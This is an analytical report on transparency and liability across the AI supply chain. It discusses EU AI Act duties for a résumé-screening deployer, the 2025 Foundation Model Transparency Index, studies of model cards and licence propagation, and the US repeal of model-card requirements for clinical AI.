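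In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) consider a company in almost the same position as the résumé firm. It uses another company's model, without fine-tuning, to extract information from résumés, score applicants and produce a shortlist. People make the final decision. The researchers worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn the Act's requirements into a list of questions such a company should be able to answer.

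The company is responsible for many aspects of the finished system, including risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Some of these duties depend on facts that only the model's developer knows. Punzi and colleagues argue that missing information could prevent the company from collecting the evidence it needs to show compliance. The employer may then struggle to oversee a system that its supplier does not fully understand. They illustrate their questions with a simplified example and leave empirical testing for later, so they identify where information might go missing but do not measure how often it does.

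A developer that builds the screener itself has both sets of duties, but also both sets of information. This gives large developers an advantage over small firms that build on their models.

A developer's description of its product's purpose can also affect who has which duties. Under Article 25, a business that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. If the clinics used a general-purpose chatbot instead of the screener to rank applicants, they might become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker would ordinarily have to cooperate with them, supply the necessary information and give them reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

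A one-sentence exclusion in the chatbot's terms could therefore leave the clinics with the provider's duties and no right to the maker's help. OpenAI's and Anthropic's use policies do not seem to exclude hiring, since both allow it with human review. An exclusion would also make less difference to the résumé firm, because the firm is the screener's provider from the start and the model's developer must give it the Article 53 documentation either way.

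Outsiders cannot easily check the quality of this documentation, because developers give it to customers and regulators, not to the public. The Act does require developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the code of practice encourages signatories to consider publishing more. These duties took effect in August 2025, and regulators have been able to impose penalties since August 2026.

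*MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for choosing language models for the German public sector, also compares each model's documentation with what the code of practice requires. The paper warns that poor documentation shifts the work of assessing risks from the provider to the institution adopting the model. A company with a dozen employees probably lacks the staff to do this work, though a city government may have enough.

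### Who pays if the model is faulty

A customer might care less about the documentation if the developer promised to pay for any faults. *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023), by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their services "as is", disclaimed any warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy, and excluded liability for most kinds of damages. At least four also capped their liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid.

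Suppose the résumé firm had paid one of these developers $3,000 and then lost $50,000 in a discrimination case because of a fault in the model. The firm could have recovered $3,000 at most, and perhaps nothing if the terms excluded that kind of loss. Under Anthropic's terms at the time, the firm would also have had to cover Anthropic's costs if someone sued Anthropic over almost anything related to the firm's access, even if the firm had followed the rules.

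Under some of these terms, foresight did not affect liability. OpenAI excluded liability to its customers for indirect damages even if someone had told it that such damages were possible.

While legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, some people argued that it should regulate only the businesses at the end of the supply chain, because those businesses would refuse to buy a model unless its developer supplied enough information and guarantees. The Future of Life Institute replied that developers were not offering such assurances voluntarily and that small customers had no power to demand them. The institute had a position to defend, but the wording of the contracts supports its point about guarantees. The contracts are weaker evidence for its point about information, because a company can describe a product's faults thoroughly and still refuse to pay for the harm they cause.

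The 2023 terms may no longer apply. OpenAI's *Service terms* divide responsibility in a similar way for GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. As between OpenAI and the builder, the builder is "solely responsible" for its instructions and for any output based on them. A recruiter who built a screener this way would be responsible for marks that OpenAI's model produced. Such clauses divide losses between the companies that agreed to them, but they do not stop the rejected applicant from suing either company, because she never agreed to them.

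### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The most detailed evidence about what developers publish comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton created in 2023. "Foundation model" is another common name for a general-purpose model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point with no half marks. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens downstream, such as how people use it.

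For each indicator, the researchers specify what a company must disclose and give an example of a good answer. Two of them score every company separately and then discuss differences. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores before discussion. Each company could then respond. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost ten points.

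A company's score depends partly on how much effort it puts into the process. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. The compiled reports scored about half as high. Companies that write their own reports can release information that outsiders could not have found, but companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive.

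The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score, at 14. (Stanford's research centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues disclose and say did not affect the results.)

### Rules for use and records of use

Developers scored much higher for disclosing their rules than for disclosing what customers do with their models. The table shows the share of available points that developers earned on five topics in 2025.

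| Topic | Average of 13 companies | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | IBM | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help for businesses in reducing risks | 75% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Acceptable-use policy | 69% | 100% | 60% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Risks of the model | 32% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 100% | 40% |
| Impact: who uses the model, and in which products | 29% | 29% | 14% | 14% | 86% | 86% |
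| Usage data: how much, for what and where | 25% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

All 13 companies disclosed who may use their models and which uses they permit or forbid. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose most where regulators expect it or where it is a normal part of releasing a product. Their usage and impact indicators cover less familiar information, such as the five largest business users, the five largest government contracts, and a representative sample of requests sorted by purpose. Estimating w, the share of a model's requests that involve hiring, would require this kind of information, which most companies do not publish.

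Anthropic was an exception among the large developers because it had published findings from a million consumer conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks people use Claude for.

IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, raise the averages considerably. Without them, the average for usage data falls from 25 to about 13 per cent. They may also have scored highly without knowing much about how their models are used. In 2025 the researchers began awarding a point if a company disclosed that it did not have the information and named the party that did. IBM and Writer both said they lacked information from deployers about how much people used their models and for what. Writer earned every point for usage data, although no company published detailed figures on the amount of use.

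This rule is fair if the aim is to reward honesty, and the admission is useful because customers learn that the developer doesn't monitor use. But a reader could easily take a score of 100 per cent for usage data to mean that Writer knows how people use its model.

Companies also published less about risks than about capabilities. Twelve of the 13 released tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results attract customers, while published risks could attract lawsuits. The Character.AI case gives companies some reason to worry, since Google's internal warnings about an earlier model helped the claim against Google survive.

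No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so a good result may partly reflect test questions that were in the training data.

Even a full disclosure may not help a particular customer much. IBM, which earned every point for risks, reported that one of its Granite models scored 0.85 for discrimination on a standard test, where higher scores are better. The résumé firm could use that figure to compare models that had taken the same test, but not to work out how many applicants the screener would mark down or whether employment gaps were part of the problem. Earlier editions of the index gave points for even vaguer statements, such as a company's description of its language model as capable of "text generation", but the researchers have since tightened that indicator.

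### Business customers and consumers

The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) disclosed much more than the rest, averaging 68 points. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged about 30, and the two that focus on consumers, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5.

One explanation is that businesses ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build on it. IBM advertises its models on this basis. If this explanation is correct, the theory that customers will demand the information they need is partly right, despite the disclaimers in the 2023 contracts.

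The evidence for this is thin, because the business group has only four members and one of them, Amazon, scored 39. Some companies also drew the opposite conclusion about what business customers need. One that declined to take part told the researchers that this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that focus on businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI, both in the mixed group, also sell models to many firms like the résumé firm, yet they scored 46 and 35.

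Customers may also fail to find what a developer has published. For the six companies that did not write their own reports, the researchers searched for information themselves and also had an AI agent search. The agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. They had missed the most on downstream topics such as use and policies, with up to 14 indicators for a single company. The agent also returned irrelevant material, which the researchers needed their own expertise to identify. A small firm choosing a model is likely to overlook more than these researchers did after weeks on the task.

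### How much of the 2025 fall is real

A fall from 58 to 41 looks like a sharp retreat into secrecy, but most of it came from a change in the companies scored. The researchers scored 14 developers in 2024 and 13 in 2025, and only nine of these were the same. The published scores allow a rough division of the 17-point fall:

- Five developers left the index. They had scored above average in 2024, and their departure accounts for about three points.
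- Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined it. They averaged 21.5, which accounts for eight or nine points.
- The nine companies in both editions scored lower on average, which accounts for the remaining five or six points.

The changes varied widely across those nine companies. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29, while IBM's rose by 31 and Writer's by 16. OpenAI's fell by 14, and the other four each fell by less than ten. Without Mistral and Meta, the average score rose by about two points, although five of the remaining seven companies scored lower than before.

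The test also became harder. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but only nine of them carried over unchanged to 2025. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators and altered, split or merged the rest, often to require more specific answers. They also compiled the reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own the year before. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could easily have lost points.

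Some companies, however, disclosed less than they had before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither did so in 2025. Meta had listed the kinds of request that Llama 2 should refuse, including requests for unqualified medical, financial and legal advice, but it published no such list for Llama 4. In 2024, OpenAI described how it enforced its usage policy with automated classifiers, human reviewers, warnings and bans. The corresponding document for its o3 model was much less detailed.

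The index cannot show whether companies have become more or less open about how people use their models, because most of its indicators on that subject were new in 2025. Four of the five usage data indicators had no earlier version, and the researchers kept only one of the seven impact indicators.

*MÖVE* suggests a different reason for the decline: companies may be releasing models faster than they can document them. That might explain less detailed documents, but not why a company would withhold a figure it has already calculated. Companies gave reasons for many of the gaps. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google cited trade secrets and the danger of helping attackers, among other reasons. These reasons are stronger for training methods than for a count of customers by industry, which might interest a competitor but would be of little use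 to an attacker.

The 2025 scores are for models current in May of that year, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. Both companies have since released several newer models and rewritten their policies. Wan and colleagues expected scores on training data to improve in later editions because the AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of that data. The Act does not require developers to publish how customers use their models.

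### What the index measures

A company gets a point on the index when it has published something that fits an indicator's description. The researchers do not check whether a use policy prevents violations or whether a list of risks matches what later goes wrong. All indicators count equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its organisation chart as for disclosing misuse incidents. Two companies with the same total may therefore have told their customers very different things.

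The index also covers only public information. A developer with a low score might still send its business customers excellent documentation under the AI Act, and a high-scoring developer might have studied hiring tools no more carefully than its competitors. IBM's score of 95 is therefore good evidence that it answers questions about its models, but hardly any evidence that it can predict violations better than OpenAI, which scored 35.

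The index shows that some developers publish more when asked. In 2024, the researchers asked companies for reports instead of relying on what was already public. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and every company that had also taken part in 2023 released some. The new information made up about half the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. Much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58 came from such disclosures. Several companies also set up internal procedures for preparing their reports.

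The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that refused told the researchers that its team was too busy, and another said that it did not consider itself an AI developer. Because participation is voluntary, the researchers could respond to refusals only by publishing scores anyway, which they did for six companies.

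The new disclosures in 2024 are evidence about developers. The researchers did not ask whether any deployer had read them or changed a product afterward.

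## Whether disclosures change what deployers do

A warning about employment gaps helps a rejected applicant only if someone at the clinics or the software firm receives it, reads it and acts on it in a way that prevents violations. A study can show that one of these steps succeeds without showing whether the next one does.

| Step | In the résumé case | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | The warning reaches the clinics as well as the software firm | Records of what each supplier passed on |
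| Read | Whoever buys or sets up the screener opens the document and understands it | Counts of views, or questions to staff |
| Act | The clinics drop the fixed cut-off, or a manager reads every low-scoring résumé | A comparison of clinics with and without the warning |
| Violations fall | Fewer women unlawfully lose interviews | The same comparison, using applicants' results |

Losses at each step multiply:

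F = r × d × a × e

F is the overall fall in violations. r is the share of employers needing a warning that receive it, d is the share of recipients that read it, and a is the share of readers that act on it. e is the proportion by which acting on it reduces an employer's violations. Suppose 90 per cent of employers receive a warning, 40 per cent of those read it, half the readers change something, and the change halves their violations. Violations then fall by only 9 per cent. In the earlier example of 1,000 employers who together commit ten violations a year, the expected number would drop to about nine. The yearly count typically varies by about three in either direction by chance, so nobody could detect the drop from one year's figures.

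The real fall could be smaller still, because employers who read warnings are probably the careful ones, who already break the law less often. It could also be much larger if the software firm reads the warning and corrects the scores itself, because every clinic that buys the screener would then benefit, even if it never reads the warning.

European inspectors found that almost every company had safety data sheets, but they did not learn whether the sheets prevented injuries. Research on AI documentation has similar gaps.

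### Adding model cards to 42 models

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. In October 2022, about 43 per cent of the site's 74,970 models had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. But only 17.4 per cent of the cards had a section on the model's limitations, so most gave readers no such warning to act on.

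Cards and downloads may be linked because good cards attract users, or because developers write cards only for models that are already popular. To find out, the researchers picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of them, who worked for Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model, averaging about 600 words and taking about 40 minutes. The team added 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

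Downloads across the whole site might have been rising or falling anyway. The researchers therefore also followed 92 control models of similar age and popularity, whose cards were just as poor and which they left alone. They divided each model's weekly downloads by its own earlier average, so that a few very popular models would not dominate the result. They then compared the two changes, a method called difference-in-differences:

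effect = change for models with new cards − change for control models

| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their downloads | 95% interval | Change for controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to 5.9% | +2.4% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% | 10.6% to 47.5% | No significant change |

The 29 per cent rise comes from the smaller, second batch. In the larger first batch, the models with new cards did no better than the controls. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect there. That explanation is weak because the second batch's cards went up only a week later, so the three weeks that followed also included Thanksgiving. The control models were measured over the holiday as well.

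The small number of models may explain more of it. With 16 models, one whose downloads quadrupled would raise the average by nearly 19 percentage points. A simple average over all 42 models gives a rise of about 12 per cent. Weighting the more precise batch more heavily gives about 3 per cent, close to the rise among the first batch's controls, which had no new cards.

Even a clear rise in downloads would show only that better documentation affects which models people choose. Some of those people presumably read the cards, so the experiment offers some evidence about reading and downloading, but none about what anyone did with the model afterwards.

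Download counts may even move in the wrong direction. If a recruiter read "do not use this model to rank applicants" and went elsewhere, the count would be lower even though the warning had worked. If another recruiter downloaded the model because the card had clear installation instructions, then ignored the limitations it listed, the count would be higher. If use of a model rises by 29 per cent, the card would have to cut the violation rate by about 22 per cent to keep total violations from rising.

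### Licence terms that disappear

Some machine-learning licences forbid uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making. These restrictions can influence the eventual deployer only if whoever builds a product on the model passes them on.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often licence labels are preserved from dataset to model to application. They started with datasets on Hugging Face, found models whose developers declared using them for training, and then searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for applications that used those models. They recorded the licence at each stage and sorted the licences into seven categories, including "permissive", for licences that allow almost any use, and one for the machine-learning licences. This produced 232,270 chains, each linking one dataset, one model and one application.

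In 91,067 chains, or 39 per cent, a component with no declared licence fed into one with a definite licence. For example, 1,656 of the applications use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a language model with a permissive licence. Its developers declare 21 datasets, nine of which have no licence, so the creators of those nine keep all rights to them. A programmer who checked only the model's licence would think the legal question was settled.

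Applications rarely kept the restrictions on use in a model's licence. When a model had a machine-learning licence, only 4.2 per cent of the applications built on it had a licence of that type, and most of the rest had a permissive one. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has a machine-learning licence, but 314 of the 321 applications built on it with a recognisable licence did not carry it forward. These figures exclude the many applications that declared no licence.

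If the résumé firm had used a model like this, the clinics might see a label allowing almost any use of the product, even though the underlying model came with a list of forbidden uses. In that case, the disclosure would have failed because the list never reached the clinics.

But Jewitt and colleagues tracked labels, not what people did, so a missing label is weaker evidence than it looks. A programmer could read a ban on surveillance, obey it, and still put a permissive licence on the code. Many applications on GitHub contain only the programmer's own code and fetch the model from elsewhere, so the permissive label may cover only the code, while the original licence still applies to the model. The deployer would get no notice of the ban, even though the programmer may not have removed it.

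The sample also covers only models that declare their training data, which are 7.1 per cent of those on Hugging Face, and it leans towards popular ones. The chains overlap heavily. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 21 datasets and 1,656 applications, could alone account for up to 34,776 chains, or 15 per cent of the total. The percentages are therefore shares of routes through the supply chain, not of separate decisions by programmers.

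By comparison, the study found that developers kept "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who builds on a piece of software to share their work on the same terms, 39 per cent of the time when they built a model into an application. Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have had tools that detect these licences automatically for decades. No such tool warns a programmer that a model's licence forbids medical use. A restriction that software can read might reach more deployers than one in a document, although developers may also keep copyleft licences for other reasons, such as long familiarity with them.

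### Model cards in American hospitals

The US federal government tried requiring disclosure for tools sold to a much more expert group of deployers. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a programme that certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In late 2023, ONC finalised a requirement that *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such software.

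From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a score for a patient's risk of readmission, had to let users see 31 "source attributes" of the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer would monitor it. Together, the attributes formed a model card. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

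The card a hospital got could be incomplete, and access to it could be restricted. Under the wording in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software had to give access to "a limited set of identified users", and for some attributes it could indicate that the information was unavailable.

ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) promoted the cards, urging clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!" In December 2025, the agency proposed abolishing the card requirement.

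The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final version, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still eliminates the model cards, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. That change takes effect on 28 December 2026. The department estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion, but this total does not show how much the cards cost.

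### The evidence that clinicians did not read them

Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's final reasons as follows: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The reason about clinicians appears in an earlier and more cautious form in the proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). (ASTP/ONC was the agency's name at the time.)

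In the proposal, the agency wrote that, according to software developers, most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the information. It cited an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents these developers. In the letter, sent less than four months after the requirement began, the association suggested rules that the government could remove. Its members deal with clinicians constantly and may well have been right, but they also had to pay to produce the cards.

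The agency added that it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed any attribute. This lack of published evidence doesn't show whether nobody opened a card or thousands of people did.

Software companies could probably have counted how often users opened the cards, since users did so inside the companies' own products. The proposal cites usage counts for a different function, which lets clinicians combine a patient's medication list with one from another hospital. Customers of Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, had used it to reconcile 66 million medications, according to the company's test results for 2024. ASTP/ONC gave the lack of evidence that the cards were used as a reason to drop that requirement, but it also proposed dropping the medication-list requirement, on the grounds that the function was so widely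 used that companies would keep it anyway.

The agency also had no public evidence that the cards had led hospitals to remove poor algorithms or to test tools on their own patients' data. When it adopted the requirement, it estimated that better choices of sepsis tools alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. It later concluded that hospitals were not seeing the benefits it had described.

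One year was a short time to find such benefits. A hospital would have to compare tools, buy one, install it and wait for results, and a researcher would then have to collect and publish them. But the agency's original estimate was not evidence of a benefit either, because the agency made it before any hospital had seen a card under the requirement.

ONC's other arguments do not depend on whether hospitals read the cards. It considered the duty unfair because it applied to certified software but not to other technology companies selling similar tools, and developers had told it that the duty held back innovation.

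### Readers away from the bedside

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that ONC had focused on the wrong readers. A clinician on a night shift has no time to study a tool's training data, but the teams that choose software, set policy for its use and investigate safety problems can do so before any patient is involved. ONC acknowledged that transparency was valuable but removed the requirement.

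Provider groups also objected. The head of the American Medical Association wrote that ending the requirements "would weaken trust in clinical AI", according to Healthcare Dive. WEDI, a health-technology industry group, said physicians had told it that decision support was valuable, but physicians can value a sepsis alert without looking at its model card.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a card states that a sepsis tool catches 80 per cent of cases. A hospital's safety team runs the tool on the records of 100 past sepsis patients, and it catches 60. If the tool caught 80 per cent of cases among that hospital's patients, the chance of a result this poor would be well below 1 in 10,000. The team can refuse the tool or ask the supplier to explain. Without the card, the team would still know that the tool had missed 40 patients, but not that this was far worse than the developer had found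 elsewhere. The card could therefore affect the care of every later sepsis patient at the hospital, even if only three people there ever opened it.

California's attorney general made a fuller case for the cards in a letter to the federal government (California Department of Justice, 2026). The letter describes a tool that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. A 2019 study in *Science* found that the tool used health-care costs to estimate medical need. Black patients tend to have less access to care, so less is spent on them than on equally sick white patients, and the tool underestimated how ill they were. A card that said the tool predicted cost might have alerted a careful buyer to the problem, which a nurse looking at one patient's score would have had little chance of noticing.

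The attorney general's office began asking hospitals about such tools in August 2022. Many hospitals said they relied on the supplier's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how suppliers had built their models, because suppliers treated the details as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this made the results fairer. The attorney general wrote that providers had stressed their need for clear and complete information, and concluded that ONC was wrong to doubt the demand for it.

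The letter also cites the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. In a March 2025 survey of its membership, about 90 per cent of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The coalition later introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. The attorney general argued that if some providers found the federal cards hard to use, ONC should improve them rather than abolish them.

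This is good evidence that hospitals want information, but not that they use it. The inquiry began more than two years before the federal cards appeared. A hospital that took a supplier's word that a tool was unbiased might also take the supplier's model card on trust. That would be risky, since Texas had reached a settlement with a health-care AI company over false claims about its products, as the California Department of Justice notes. The coalition's survey is less persuasive than the example of the 36 health systems, because nearly anyone would agree that transparency is important when asked, and the respondents included technology companies and academics. The health systems took on cards that no federal rule obliged them to have, though that shows only that the cards reached them.

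A hospital that builds a predictive tool for its certified software must supply the attributes itself. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* states that this requirement led several large academic medical centres to adopt model cards for their internal tools, but gives no data. If this is correct, writing a card may affect behaviour even where reading one does not, because a team that must describe how it validated a tool has a reason to validate it.

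Many hospitals had staff who could have used the cards. In a 2023 national survey, 61 per cent of hospitals that used predictive models said they had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data. The cards cannot have caused these evaluations, because the requirement began two years later. Even among hospitals, roughly four in ten users of these models reported no such check, and those hospitals may have been the least likely to open a card.

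### What hospitals can do without the cards

From 28 December, a hospital will get this information only if it asks. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, monitor the tools and record how often staff override them. A large hospital group may be able to insist on such a contract, but a small rural hospital may have no more bargaining power than the résumé firm has with its model's developer.

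The advice to keep records draws on a Medicare trial that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 per cent after human clinicians reviewed the cases. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained government records through a lawsuit.

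No model card could have supplied that figure in advance, because it depended on how Texas reviewers handled real requests. It corresponds to k, the deployer's effect on the rate at which a model goes wrong, in the formula for counting violations. A researcher would also need records like these to test whether a disclosure had made any difference. The trial is evidence for the value of checking results, but it is not evidence for or against disclosure because it did not compare reviewers who had seen a model card with reviewers who had not.

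### General-purpose models are a harder case

Useful disclosure is much easier for hospital tools because they have a stated purpose. The developer of a sepsis alert knows what hospitals will use it for, and so can report how many cases it misses and in which patients. The developer of the model behind the résumé screener cannot give the clinics an equivalent figure.

The hospital cards had other advantages. They followed a standard list of 31 items and appeared inside software the hospital already used. A warning from a general-purpose developer has to pass through the software firm, which may not want to tell its customers about a fault. Hospitals also often have committees to assess new technology, whereas a regional chain of clinics buying a recruitment tool probably leaves that to one busy manager.

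The hospital case may understate what disclosure can do, though, because ONC's complaint was about clinicians who were busy treating patients. A programmer at the software firm reads technical documents as part of the job, while the product is still easy to change. If the developer's documentation explained that scores fall for applicants with employment gaps, the programmer could tell the model to ignore gaps and test the result, which could protect applicants at every clinic that bought the screener.

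The hospital case probably makes disclosure by general-purpose developers look more effective than it is. The programmer's advantage applies only to faults that the software firm can fix alone. To prevent hiring discrimination, the clinics would also have to act, and their warning would be vaguer than the one hospitals received and might never reach them. The StarCoder figures are a further reason for doubt, since programmers who build on a model often do not pass on its restrictions. Nobody established whether the cards improved hospitals' decisions, so this conclusion is only about how favourable the conditions were.

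### How a developer could test its warnings

A developer that sells its model through an API could test whether warnings work by sending a specific warning about employment gaps to a random half of its recruitment customers and the usual general statement about bias to the other half. A few months later, it could ask both groups whether employers using their products had a fixed cut-off score and whether a person read the low-scoring résumés. Careful businesses are more likely to read warnings, but random assignment would put about the same share of them in each group.

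If people read low-scoring résumés at 20 per cent of employers and the specific warning would raise this to 30 per cent, the developer would need about 290 employers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether the warning prevented violations would require many more. If 1 per cent of employers break the law in a year and the warning would halve that, the developer would need about 4,700 employers in each group, and someone would have to establish which of them had broken the law. A large developer could therefore measure whether its customers act on a warning, but it would find it hard to measure the effect on violations.

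Customers might exaggerate how careful they were, so the developer should check a sample of their answers. The developer might also be reluctant to give half its customers a weaker warning about a fault it knew of. It could reduce that problem by keeping the trial short and then sending everyone whichever version of the warning worked better.

The legal risk may be the greater deterrent to running such an experiment. Under the California Supreme Court's reasoning in the asbestos case, a supplier can leave warnings to its customer only if it actually and reasonably relies on that customer to pass them on. Without the experiment, a developer could go on assuming that software firms told employers about the fault. If the experiment showed that they seldom did, the developer could no longer claim to be relying on them reasonably.
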